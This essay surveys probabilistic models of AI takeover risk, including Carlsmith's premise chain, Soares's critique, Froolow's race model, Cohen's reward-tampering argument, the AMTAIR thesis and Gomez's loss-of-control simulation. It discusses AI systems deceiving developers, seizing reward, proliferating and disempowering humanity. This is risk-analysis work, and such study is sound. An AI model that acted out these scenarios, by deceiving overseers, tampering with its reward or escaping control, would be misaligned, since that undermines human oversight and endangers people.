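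Feasibility and design do not affect the last column, since the existence of an AGI already guarantees both. Using 65% twice therefore lowers the forecasts for AGI and for catastrophe by 2070, but not the estimate that answers the prize question.

The incentive table also removes nearly half of the risk, because it assumes that people who recognise a dangerous AGI mostly decide against it. If the probability of an incentive were 80% in every row, as in Carlsmith's second premise, the risk by 2070 would rise from 1.6% to 2.9%, and the risk given AGI from 4.9% to 8.0%. Pilditch explains the 1% by asking why anyone would want an AGI that they could neither trust nor control. That is persuasive for one careful developer, but less so for a world with many developers, where Carlsmith expects levels of caution to vary widely and a single reckless one might be enough. Pilditch allows for accidents,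 deception by the AGI and malicious people only through the 50% chance that somebody builds an unwanted AGI and the 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

### Reception and the 2023 revision

The essay received no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a comment on Manifund, Pilditch later called it one of the most upvoted and least criticised entries to the original contest. He gave himself a 42% total chance of winning one of the six prizes in the Open Philanthropy contest. His entry raised no money on Manifund, according to the contest page there.

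He revised the essay for that contest in spring 2023 and posted it as TD_Pilditch. In an opening note, he acknowledged that rapid progress in GPT models had probably raised several of his inputs, especially the feasibility of building AGI soon. He did not recalculate them, but he dropped the forecasts of when AGI would arrive and kept only the question about catastrophe given AGI by 2070, with the same answers of 5.32% and 11.22%. Changing the feasibility input alone would not change those answers.

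The revision adds a claim that the risk accelerates. The first five percentage points take nearly 50 years to build up, and the next five take about 30. This curve follows largely from Pilditch's assumption that the inputs rise in straight lines, though he describes it as derived from basic principles rather than assumed. If two probabilities both rise from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, their product rises from 1% to 4% and then to 9%, so the product accelerates even though neither input does. Pilditch chose straight lines for simplicity, and a different assumption about the trends would give a different curve.

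The program also calculates each year separately, using that year's susceptibility, opacity and blindness, so the figures for 2070 and 2100 do not follow one AGI through time. The 2100 calculation therefore treats an AGI built in 2050 as if it were released into the conditions of 2100. The contest question had no deadline for the catastrophe, so neither figure answers it exactly. Pilditch recognised the problem of sequence in a footnote and suggested a dynamic Bayesian network, which would link each year's propositions to those of the year before.

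## How the result changes with the structure of the model

Pilditch's network connects more causes than Carlsmith's chain, but neither represents the order of events, which can decide the outcome. For example, solving alignment may prevent a takeover, but only if researchers do it before the takeover would happen. In 2023 Froolow entered a second essay in the Open Philanthropy contest to see how much the order matters. He kept premises like Carlsmith's and the numbers from his own survey, but changed the model's structure.

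### A race between catastrophe and alignment

Froolow compares a premise chain to a hurdles race with one runner, where humanity is destroyed only if the runner clears every hurdle. His new model has three runners: a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic, an asteroid impact or a lasting totalitarian government. Each step takes time, and the first runner to finish decides the outcome.

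A simulated run could go like this, with invented dates:

1. The program draws a date for the invention of AI from the survey answers, which Froolow capped at 2070. Suppose it draws 2041.
2. It decides at random whether each premise holds, using the average survey answer as the probability. Suppose they all hold.
3. It draws a date for the resulting catastrophe, 2056.
4. It draws a date for a solution to alignment, 2049.
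5. It checks for unrelated catastrophes and finds none before 2056.
6. Alignment came first, so the program records a good outcome.

This run would count as a catastrophe in a premise chain, because every premise holds, but in the race model it would count as one only if alignment had arrived after 2056.

Over thousands of runs, the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 6.7%, about a third lower than the 9.8% produced by the same numbers in a chain. Froolow mistakenly calls this an increase at one point. Not all of the fall is an improvement, because in some runs another disaster happened first.

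Uncertainty doesn't change the mean risk in a model that multiplies independent probabilities, but it lowers the mean in this model, because the result depends on whether alignment or catastrophe comes first. The median survey answers are 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, so a model that used only the medians would always have alignment arrive too late. If catastrophe is instead equally likely to come in 2045 or 2065, and alignment in 2050 or 2070, alignment comes first in one of the four combinations, which cuts the risk by a quarter.

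About 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe. If alignment came first in exactly that share of cases, the risk would fall only to 7.8%. The rest of the drop probably comes from unrelated disasters and from pairing one person's alignment date with another's catastrophe date.

The race may also partly double-count the chance that people solve alignment in time. Respondents who expected this had a reason to give lower probabilities for the later premises, and the model then lets alignment interrupt the catastrophe again. Froolow tries to avoid this by treating the alignment premise as the chance that alignment is too easy to need any work. But respondents had answered a different question, which was whether aligned systems would at first be much harder to build.

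Froolow also ran the model with fixed dates for the invention of AI. Moving the date from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though he doubted the model was sophisticated enough to support this figure. The benefit depends on his assumption that alignment research mainly needs time. If researchers need advanced systems to study, delaying those systems would delay the research too.

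Froolow lists other weaknesses. The model treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, and it can't represent governments that respond to danger by funding more research. He also assumed that respondents who gave no date for alignment thought it impossible. In a trial version, he also counted it as success if a test detected misaligned AI before anyone gave it power, and this lowered the probability of catastrophe much further. He guessed that plausibly modelling alignment as several steps could halve the risk again. He claims only that his model suits a question involving dates, not that it is better than Carlsmith's in general.

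### Soares and Carlsmith on the same chain

Froolow's race still assumes that an AI catastrophe requires a series of things to happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, thinks this assumption makes survival look too likely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he began by putting his own numbers into the three-premise version of the report's argument.

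| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **about 5%** | **77%** |

Both men used the same chain, so its structure alone cannot explain the gap. Soares's estimate is almost five times Carlsmith's on the last premise and almost three times Carlsmith's on the second. Soares expects developers under pressure to deploy systems even when the danger is visible, and he doubts that governments would learn from early disasters. He points to the weak response to COVID-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, research bans and intense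 international coordination would follow.

One of the disagreements between Soares and Carlsmith affects the structure of the model. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. If he is right, Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are nearly one event, and anyone who gives the fifth a moderate probability is counting the same obstacle twice. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic to this and said he was thinking of revising his fifth probability to reflect a stronger link between the two premises.

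### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to multiplying the probabilities of steps, building on a 2016 post by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to a way of making almost any event look unlikely. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, so Trump's chance of winning came to about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

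Yudkowsky describes three errors that can occur in such arguments:

- **Weak conditioning.** Forecasters fail to imagine how much their view of the world would change if the earlier stages had really happened.
- **Missing alternatives.** There may be a way to reach the outcome without passing every stage.
- **Middling answers.** People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, so a longer list produces a smaller product.

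The last error can be large. The links in a six-link chain must average about 89% for the chain to reach 50%, and about 96% for it to reach Soares's 77%. Someone who regards 90% as overconfident for any link can't reach either result, whatever the evidence.

Soares suspects that this explains Carlsmith's 5%. Giving every premise 50% would produce about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. If middling answers explained the result, though, Carlsmith's shorter chain should have given a much higher figure than his longer one, but both gave about 5%. This is only weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he knew the first total when he wrote the second chain. Soares's own quick estimates fell a little with more premises, from 77% with three to 69% with six.

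The Trump example also doesn't show that breaking an event into steps is a mistake. The chain rule is a theorem, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who said its best forecasters used the method all the time. Yudkowsky had also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman for dividing the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) works into many steps. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely. He wanted to see more cases, including successful ones, before anyone called the method a fallacy.

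Another commenter used Kaufman's numbers to show why conditioning is hard. Kaufman's estimates implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step. It is difficult to account for such an explanation in each of about 30 separate estimates.

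Carlsmith replied to Soares that some events do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill is in choosing steps that match how the event would happen. If one underlying fact would make several steps more likely, he thinks it should be a separate premise, and he suggests fast takeoff and general incompetence as candidates.

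The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out the opposite mistake, where listing many alternative routes can make the total probability too high. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one occurs is 18%. If a forecaster is uneasy about going below 10% for any route and assigns 10% to each, that chance rises to 65%.

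### Survival as a chain

In his review, Soares asks forecasters to write a chain of conditions for survival as well as one for catastrophe. His example has three conditions: people have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and competently. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares chose these figures for illustration, and they are not his own estimates.

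Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 38%.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) later gave a much longer list of things that have to go right, which fall into three groups. World conditions have to allow a plan that uses AI to prevent disaster, and a leading organisation has to have time to carry it out. Researchers have to solve alignment, partly before they have a dangerous system to study. The first organisation to build such a system has to recognise real solutions, notice warning signs and avoid leaking its technology. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes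 above 90%.

He treats his conditions as correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Its chance of survival is therefore higher than if the conditions were independent and their probabilities were simply multiplied. He also accepts that some conditions can replace others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

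Soares's post gives no probabilities for the separate conditions. Froolow admired Soares's criticism of the chain but regretted the missing numbers, because readers can test a numerical model in ways they can't test a list. He complained that writers on AI risk often hint at a private model too complicated to explain. An invented version of Soares's argument shows what numbers would add. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent about AI, in which case it meets each condition with a probability of 95%. Otherwise, it meets each with a probability of 20%.

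| Number of conditions | Survival, with competence shared | Survival, if the conditions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 0.0002% |

With shared competence, the result depends mostly on the 10%, and lengthening the list changes it only modestly. Soares similarly names humanity's future competence as the one variable that could overturn his argument.

Under the post, a commenter called titotal objected that Soares's list assumes, without stating it, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which titotal thinks is quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human reasoning is weak enough for an early AGI to surpass it easily. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar case with what amounts to an OR gate inside this step. AI could have many advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and any one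 of them might be enough to outperform people quickly. If there were five independent advantages, each with a 30% chance of being sufficient, the chance that at least one was sufficient would be 83%. But all five could fail together if winning a conflict depends mainly on factories, armies and other physical resources.

### Catastrophe by default and muddling through

In his entry to the Future Fund contest, Michael Cohen put the risk above 35%, the threshold for an upper prize. He had published a peer-reviewed argument that a sufficiently advanced agent trained by reward would interfere with the process that supplies the reward, with catastrophic consequences. The entry treats this outcome as the default and estimates the chances of avoiding it. Cohen made these estimates optimistic so that his figure for the risk would be a lower bound.

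The MTAIR article cites Cohen's entry as a model in which survival requires several successes, but a commenter on the entry pointed out that any one of Cohen's escape routes would be enough. Catastrophe then requires all of them to fail, which makes the argument a premise chain like Carlsmith's. The resulting probability can still be high. If there are four independent escape routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 41%. Some of Cohen's routes do require many successes, though. For example, a ban on dangerous AI has to cover every country that determined researchers might move to.

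The estimate also depends on whether the default is right. Several commenters doubted that an agent must pursue reward just because it understands where its reward comes from. A monk, for example, may know that narcotics would feel wonderful and still refuse them. Peer reviewers assessed the argument but not the probabilities, and Cohen changed the entry's title after a reader said it implied that they had reviewed both. His conclusion applies to a particular way of building AI. A different essay of his, which later won a third prize from Open Philanthropy, argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe from existential risk.

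Holden Karnofsky rejects the idea that survival requires a long series of good decisions. He has written stories in which a leading laboratory and a monitoring organisation make many good decisions, but he thinks there is a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover even if the community working on existential risk hardly grows. The MTAIR article points out that humanity got through earlier dangers such as the Cold War without a plan for complete security, so a model that requires such a plan would have been too pessimistic about them.

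*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) also considers several ways humanity could survive. It starts from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. Each story describes a way for one premise to fail, and the paper uses the stories to make rough estimates of the risk.

Soares would answer that AI differs from earlier dangers because many groups may be able to build it, any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and safety requires somebody to build an aligned system and quickly use it to end the danger. Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report made a related criticism of its framing. Avoiding catastrophe up to some date is easier than reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, so a forecaster with the second goal in mind will list more things that must go right.

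The choice between the two structures therefore depends on beliefs about whether a single failure would be fatal, how quickly it would spread, and whether people could correct it. Participants in the workshop on the MTAIR model thought that Carlsmith's structure was somewhat optimistic, but they did not want to replace it with an equally one-sided model of survival. The article suggests building both kinds of model and comparing them in detail.

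### Averaging over structures

Suppose a forecaster gives half of their weight to a chain that puts the risk at 5% and half to a model of survival that puts it at 60%. The average is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60%, or 32.5%. The last column below shows the results if new evidence doubles the probability of one link in the chain, which raises the chain's result to 10%.

| Weight on the 60% model | Average risk | Average risk after doubling one link |
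|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| 75% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

Starting from equal weights, moving ten percentage points of weight to the pessimistic model raises the combined estimate by 5.5 percentage points, more than twice the effect of doubling the link's probability. Widening the distribution of any link does not change the combined estimate if the chain's mean stays at 5%. The weights therefore deserve more of a modeller's time than the distributions.

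An average of this kind makes sense if the two models are rival hypotheses, only one of which is right. Often they are partial descriptions of the same future. Suppose the forecaster accepts both Carlsmith's 5% for takeovers that satisfy all of his premises and the 22.5% for survival when all three of Soares's conditions hold. If meeting those conditions guarantees survival, the two cases cannot overlap. Together they cover only 27.5% of the possibilities. In the other 72.5%, some premise of the takeover chain is false and some condition for survival is missing. If q is the chance of takeover in those cases, then

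P(takeover) = 5% + 72.5% × q

The result is 12% if q is 10%, 41% if q is 50%, and 70% if q is 90%. Soares and Karnofsky disagree mainly about q, which neither chain estimates. Asking forecasters for q directly would be more informative than choosing a weight for each chain, because they would have to describe how an unprepared world might survive or how takeover might happen by an unlisted route.

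Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for the chance that an argument is unsound also applies to the structure of a model. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Carlsmith's chain has the wrong structure. His 5% estimate would fall by 1.25 percentage points, to 3.75%, if catastrophe were impossible whenever the structure is wrong, and rise by 23.75 points, to 28.75%, if catastrophe were then certain. An estimate of 90% could fall by up to 22.5 points but rise by at most 2.5. Doubt about structure can therefore raise a low estimate more than it can lower it, and the reverse is true of a high estimate. Soares allows for this, since part of his remaining hope is that his whole model is badly wrong.

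### Routes that skip the catastrophe

A chain can also miss routes because one of its steps is an event that takeover doesn't require. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate these routes explicitly. Let C be a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and E a permanent outcome, which may be extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting disempowerment. Let Q be the probability of avoiding every such outcome after C has happened. Then

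P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The last term includes permanent disempowerment that happens gradually, without any disaster. The equation is true by definition and does not require the events to be independent. The paper gives no values for the equation's terms.

Carlsmith's figures can fill in the first part if C is the trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise. The probability of C is 13.5%, and the chance that it leads to a permanent catastrophe is 40% × 95%, or 38%, which gives a total of 5.1%. Leaving out the last term sets it to zero. If a gradual takeover instead has a 5% chance of happening in the 86.5% of cases without such damage, that adds 4.3 percentage points and nearly doubles the total. Carlsmith thinks routes outside his premises add much less. In his replies to Soares, he argues that almost any story of catastrophe would include large-scale damage, so the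 size of the last term depends partly on whether a quiet transfer of power counts as damage.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying a single list of factors for every route. If any factor in a product is zero, the whole risk is zero, which is right only if that factor is necessary. Autonomy is not always necessary, because people can do great harm by misusing a system that has little of it. Their definition of risk includes such misuse, which Carlsmith excludes, so a total from their equation would cover more than takeover.

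Their equation also shows why forecasters should not judge a policy by its effect on one link. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and 20% of catastrophes are permanent, so the risk of a permanent catastrophe is 2%. A new safety rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe to 5%, mostly by preventing the milder ones, and the risk of a permanent one falls to 1.5%. Of the catastrophes that still happen, 30% are now permanent, up from 20%, so someone looking only at the containment link would wrongly conclude that the rule had increased the risk.

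## Models that draw their inputs from texts and capability tests

In all the models described so far, the probabilities came from the judgment of modellers, reviewers or survey respondents. Two small projects drew their inputs from other sources. Meyer's *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, used language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. Gomez's *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, a four-week project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, started from tests of what AI systems can do.

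Meyer built AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling) to speed up the manual work of the MTAIR project. His chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that formalising one argument by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. AMTAIR produces a network in minutes.

### From a text to a network

The thesis describes the system's design in the chapter *AMTAIR*. The process goes roughly as follows:

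1. A program converts the document to a standard format and picks out the passages that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the variables and what influences what. It writes them as an outline in a notation called ArgDown, with the causes of each event indented beneath it.
3. A program turns the outline into questions, asking how likely each event is overall and under every combination of its direct causes.
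4. A language model answers the questions, and the program stores the answers in an extended outline called BayesDown.
5. Other software builds the Bayesian network and draws it as an interactive diagram.

People can correct the outline before the language model adds any probabilities. Meyer separated outlining from adding probabilities after his first attempt failed. In that attempt, the language model produced a plausible-looking network, but half of the variables were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and the probabilities had no visible connection to the text. Different runs also gave entirely different structures.

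ArgDown normally shows which claims support which, but Meyer adapted it to show causes. Arrows for support and causation can point in opposite directions. For example, the MTAIR map has an arrow from the arrival date of high-level machine intelligence to the number of remaining breakthroughs, and that arrow would have to be reversed in a causal outline.

Meyer first tested the system on a textbook example in which rain and a sprinkler can both make grass wet. Seven probabilities fully specify this network, but the program asks 18 questions. The other 11 answers should follow from those seven, so they can reveal mistakes. It rains 20% of the time, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The sprinkler must therefore run 32.2% of the time overall, and a similar calculation shows that the grass is wet 45.3% of the time. The table in the thesis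 instead has 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for the grass, so the two figures were probably swapped. The thesis presents the table as coherent because each event's probabilities add up to 100%, but they still do so despite this error.

If a probability is missing, the design uses the value that assumes the least, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question unless other information narrows it down. The thesis calls such values conservative, but they can change the result of a premise chain a lot. If Carlsmith had given no number for his last premise, the design would have used 50% instead of his 95%, and his total would have been 2.7% instead of 5.1%.

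### Carlsmith's argument as a network

AMTAIR turned Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, which needed more than 100 probability estimates, compared with six in Carlsmith's chain. AMTAIR's language model used his estimates where it could and inferred the rest, so most of the numbers in the network came from the model.

For example, the network's probability that developers deploy a potentially misaligned system is 90% if they have strong incentives and the system deceives them, and 75% without the deception. If their incentives are weak, the probabilities are 60% with deception and 30% without. These values are plausible, but none is among Carlsmith's six estimates. The prompt for this step is an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities, with no reference to the source document. Readers of the finished diagram can't easily tell which numbers came from Carlsmith.

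The network's figures for the final catastrophe are also inconsistent. It gives catastrophe an overall probability of 5%, in line with Carlsmith's result. But it puts the probability of permanent disempowerment at 20.8%, and of catastrophe at 95% if disempowerment happens and zero if it does not. These figures imply a 19.8% chance of catastrophe, about four times the stated 5%.

The 20.8% matches the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, which come before any AI system has done serious damage. The language model seems to have mistakenly assigned it to disempowerment. Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is 5.4%, and 95% of that is 5.1%. The mistake is easy to miss because the diagram displays the stored 5% instead of a figure calculated from the tables.

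Meyer's own summary of the argument has similar problems. The main text of *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six premises whose probabilities multiply to 6.4%, and its footnotes list a different set of six, whose probabilities multiply to 4.5%. The chapter gives the result as 5% both times. The footnotes leave out Carlsmith's premise about incentives and add one about deploying misaligned systems, with a probability of 70%.

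The thesis uses that 70% again, as part of "Carlsmith's original model", in an example about a policy that requires developers to prove a system is safe before deploying it. The thesis assumes this rule would cut the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%. The risk of catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. This is about the same proportion as the fall in the probability of deployment, so most of the result comes from the assumption about the rule's effectiveness. If the starting risk were the 19.8% that the network's other figures imply, the same rule would leave a risk of almost 5%.

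### How accurate the extraction was

An appendix to the thesis, *The Validation Frontier*, reports how closely AMTAIR's networks matched human work. For well-structured arguments, the F1 score for structure was about 0.75 to 0.80. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system adds incorrect items or misses correct ones. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. In 70% of cases, AMTAIR's probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates.

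A margin of 15 points is very wide for a chain of six premises. Lowering every one of Carlsmith's probabilities by 15 points would reduce his total to 0.8%, and raising every one by 15 points, with the last capped at 100%, would increase it to 18%. A hit rate of 70% is also only slightly better than the result of answering 50% to every question, which would come within 15 points of Carlsmith on four of his six premises, or 67%.

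The human standard was uncertain too. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who both have experience in formal logic, independently outlined two papers, one of them Carlsmith's. They agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships and about 70% of the variables. Their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, and on the other paper, which concerns the dangers of near-term AI, they differed by as much as 30 percentage points. That paper states that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could interpret as a probability anywhere from 40% to 70%.

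These scores deserve little weight. The appendix does not report how many documents or probabilities they cover, and the main chapter leaves comprehensive validation to future work, describing what such tests "would likely reveal". A related system has firmer results for part of the task. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), which presents a tool for automated risk assessment, reports an F1 score of 0.94 for finding arguments in a standard collection of texts and, in a different collection, 0.81 for classifying how statements relate to each other. Neither test involved turning words into probabilities, the step on which Meyer's two human readers agreed least.

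### What automation does to disagreement

Even a perfect version of AMTAIR would reproduce an author's estimate without showing whether it was right. Meyer responds to the charge of false precision in the chapter *Discussion* by pointing out that Carlsmith's 5% estimate depends on his assumptions. A perfect extraction of Soares's review would also give his estimate, 77%. The two networks could show where Soares and Carlsmith disagree, but a table of their premises already does that.

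AMTAIR could supply probabilities in minutes for arguments that have none, such as Soares's later list of things that have to go right. But these would be a language model's guesses, and the prompt does not make clear whether they are about what Soares believes or about the world. If the system were run on many authors' texts, the results might agree because of the language model and not because the authors do.

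*Discussion* also says that language models might give too much weight to the opening of a document or to authors who seem authoritative. Meyer proposes testing the system with contradictory, circular and deliberately misleading arguments, but had not yet done so.

AMTAIR could help find ambiguous wording in premises like Carlsmith's. Meyer found that extraction often fails where the text is ambiguous, and his two human readers struggled with the same passages as each other. A forecaster could run a draft premise through the system several times and rewrite it if the results varied.

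The spread of the same repeated runs would measure how consistently a language model reads a text, not how uncertain anyone should be about AI, so it would not give a useful second-order distribution for takeover. The thesis describes its framework as able to hold distributions, but the parts of the Carlsmith network printed in it have a single number for each probability. Meyer also hopes to feed in live forecasts from prediction markets, which would at least add information from outside the text. However, a market question such as whether AGI will arrive by 2030 does not match Carlsmith's definition of an APS system.

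Meyer began the project thinking that experts disagreed mainly because they misunderstood each other. By the *Conclusion*, he had decided that deep disagreements would remain even with perfect communication, and that tools like his can clarify but not resolve them.

### Gomez's model of loss of control

Francesca Gomez had worked on risk in financial services, where she helped teams decide whether a technology was safe to deploy. She found the MTAIR project's numerical model interesting but thought it would not help with such decisions. Her own model compares how dangerous an AI system is with how well people can protect against it.

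Each input starts as a statement with a range and a level of confidence. For a dangerous capability, the statement might be that someone is 90% confident that its probability of emerging after deployment is between 10% and 30%. For a protective measure, it gives a range for the probability that a claim about safety is true. The program turns each statement into a distribution and draws a value from it. It then calculates the risk in three steps:

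1. It multiplies each capability's value by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds the results to get a danger score, D. Self-proliferation, meaning that a system spreads copies of itself, might get a higher weight than persuasion.
2. It does the same for the protective measures to get a protection score, R.
3. It converts the difference between the scores into a probability with an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid.

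The last step uses the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T)))

Here T is a threshold, and k, the sensitivity, sets how steeply the risk rises around T. The risk is 50% when D exceeds R by T.

As an invented example, suppose one draw gives two capabilities values of 60% and 40%, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The danger score is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. If the protection score is 1.1, the threshold is 0 and the sensitivity is 5, the risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 18%.

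Gomez ran the calculation 10,000 times for each of two scenarios. The first used the capabilities and protections of AI systems at the time. The second was set a few years later, when capabilities had grown but protections had not.

| | Systems at the time | More capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 1 in 570 million | 1.2% |
| Median | 1 in 60 million | 14.5% |
| Highest result | 1 in 6.8 million | 80.9% |

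In the second scenario, the middle half of the results lay between 9% and 23%.

### Which inputs are measurements

Only the capability ranges in the first scenario are connected to measurements. Gomez took them from a 2024 paper in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities. Even these ranges involve judgement, because a test measures what a model can do on a set of tasks, not the probability that a capability will emerge once people are using the model.

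| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Capability ranges, first scenario | Google DeepMind's tests |
| Confidence in those ranges | Values Gomez describes as random |
| Capability ranges, second scenario | Gomez's assumption |
| Ranges and confidence for protective measures | Gomez's judgement |
| Weights, threshold and sensitivity | Gomez's judgement |

Gomez says the model's biggest limitation is that she chose the input values herself, and she suggests asking experts for them instead. Expert estimates would help with most of the inputs, but the sensitivity, k, is harder to estimate. The log-odds of losing control are k × (D − R − T), so changing k rescales the log-odds in every scenario. The median log-odds are −17.9 in the first scenario and −1.8 in the second.

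| Sensitivity | Median, systems at the time | Median, more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Gomez's value | 1 in 7,800 | 29% |
| Gomez's value | 1 in 60 million | 14.5% |
| Twice Gomez's value | 1 in 3.7 quadrillion | 2.8% |

No capability test can show which row is right. To estimate the sensitivity from data, a modeller would need danger and protection scores for both systems that escaped human control and systems that did not. The Monte Carlo simulation varies the scores but keeps the sensitivity fixed, so the range from 1.2% to 80.9% leaves out one of the largest uncertainties in the model. The very small figures in the first scenario are especially unreliable because they come from the far end of a curve that nobody has checked against real cases.

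The formula also lets any protection offset any danger, so strong safeguards against hacking would make up for skill at manipulating people. Because the scores are sums, listing one safeguard under two names would lower the estimated risk without adding any protection. Gomez concedes that the model ignores how particular protections relate to particular capabilities, and suggests a Bayesian network as an improvement.

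Her approach does have one advantage over Carlsmith's chain. When a developer releases a new model, somebody can repeat the capability tests and update the danger score, whereas most of Carlsmith's premises have no comparable test.

### From loss of control to takeover

Gomez gives a distribution for the probability that people lose control after one model is deployed. A takeover estimate usually covers all AI systems up to some date. If ten deployments each had a 14.5% risk and were independent, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 79%. The chance would be lower if the deployments shared strengths and weaknesses.

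Losing control of an AI system doesn't necessarily lead to takeover, because people might still stop it before it permanently disempowers humanity. To estimate the probability of takeover from the probability of losing control, a modeller would need a probability for Carlsmith's containment link. That probability depends on how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond, which tests of a single model can't measure.

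Neither project gives a distribution for the probability of takeover. AMTAIR's Carlsmith network uses single numbers to estimate it, and Gomez's simulation, which does use distributions, ends at loss of control.

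## Which links cause most of the spread

A distribution for the risk of takeover can be wide because every link is uncertain, or because only one or two are. Variance measures the spread of the final result as the average squared distance from its mean. A link's variance share is the part of that variance that comes from uncertainty about the link. Modellers can divide the variance among the links in two ways, which sometimes give different shares.

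### Logarithms and probabilities

The log method uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. When independent quantities are added together, so are their variances. If P is the joint probability and p₁ to p₆ are the links, then

Var(ln P) = Var(ln p₁) + … + Var(ln p₆)

Each link's share is its own term divided by the total.

The probability method works with the joint probability itself. If each link has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the links are independent, the variance of the joint probability divided by its squared mean is

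(1 + s₁²/m₁²) × … × (1 + s₆²/m₆²) − 1

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term, s²/m², for each link, so a link's own contribution to the spread is its variance divided by its squared mean. The multiplication also produces interaction terms, which combine two or more links and can't be attributed to any single one.

Suppose one link is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and a second is equally likely to be 80% or 95%. The logarithms of 5% and 50% differ by 2.30, which gives a variance of (2.30 / 2)², or 1.33. For the second link, the difference is 0.17 and the variance is 0.007. The first link therefore accounts for about 99% of the log variance. With the probability method, the terms are 0.669 for the first link, 0.007 for the second and 0.005 for the interaction, so the first link's share is 98%.

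The methods give different results when some answers are close to zero. The log method treats the gap between 0.1% and 1% as equal to the gap between 10% and 100%. The probability method treats the gap between 0.1% and 1% as tiny, because both answers make the joint probability almost zero. The log method is better for explaining why estimates differ by orders of magnitude, while the probability method is better for decisions that depend on the mean.

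### The reviewers' answers, premise by premise

The best data for a test come from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, whose answers Carlsmith published in a table. Nine of them answered all six questions. The calculation below assumes that each link's probability is drawn at random from those nine answers. The last two columns repeat it without Thorstad, whose overall estimate of 0.00002% is by far the lowest.

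| Link | Lowest and highest answer | Log variance | Share | Log variance without Thorstad | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 25% to 90% | 0.18 | 2% | 0.19 | 15% |
| 2. Incentives | 20% to 90% | 0.21 | 3% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 0.1% to 80% | 4.13 | 56% | 0.28 | 22% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 10% to 90% | 0.44 | 6% | 0.46 | 36% |
| 5. Containment fails | 0.5% to 95% | 2.39 | 32% | 0.26 | 21% |
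| 6. Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Total | | 7.38 | | 1.28 | |

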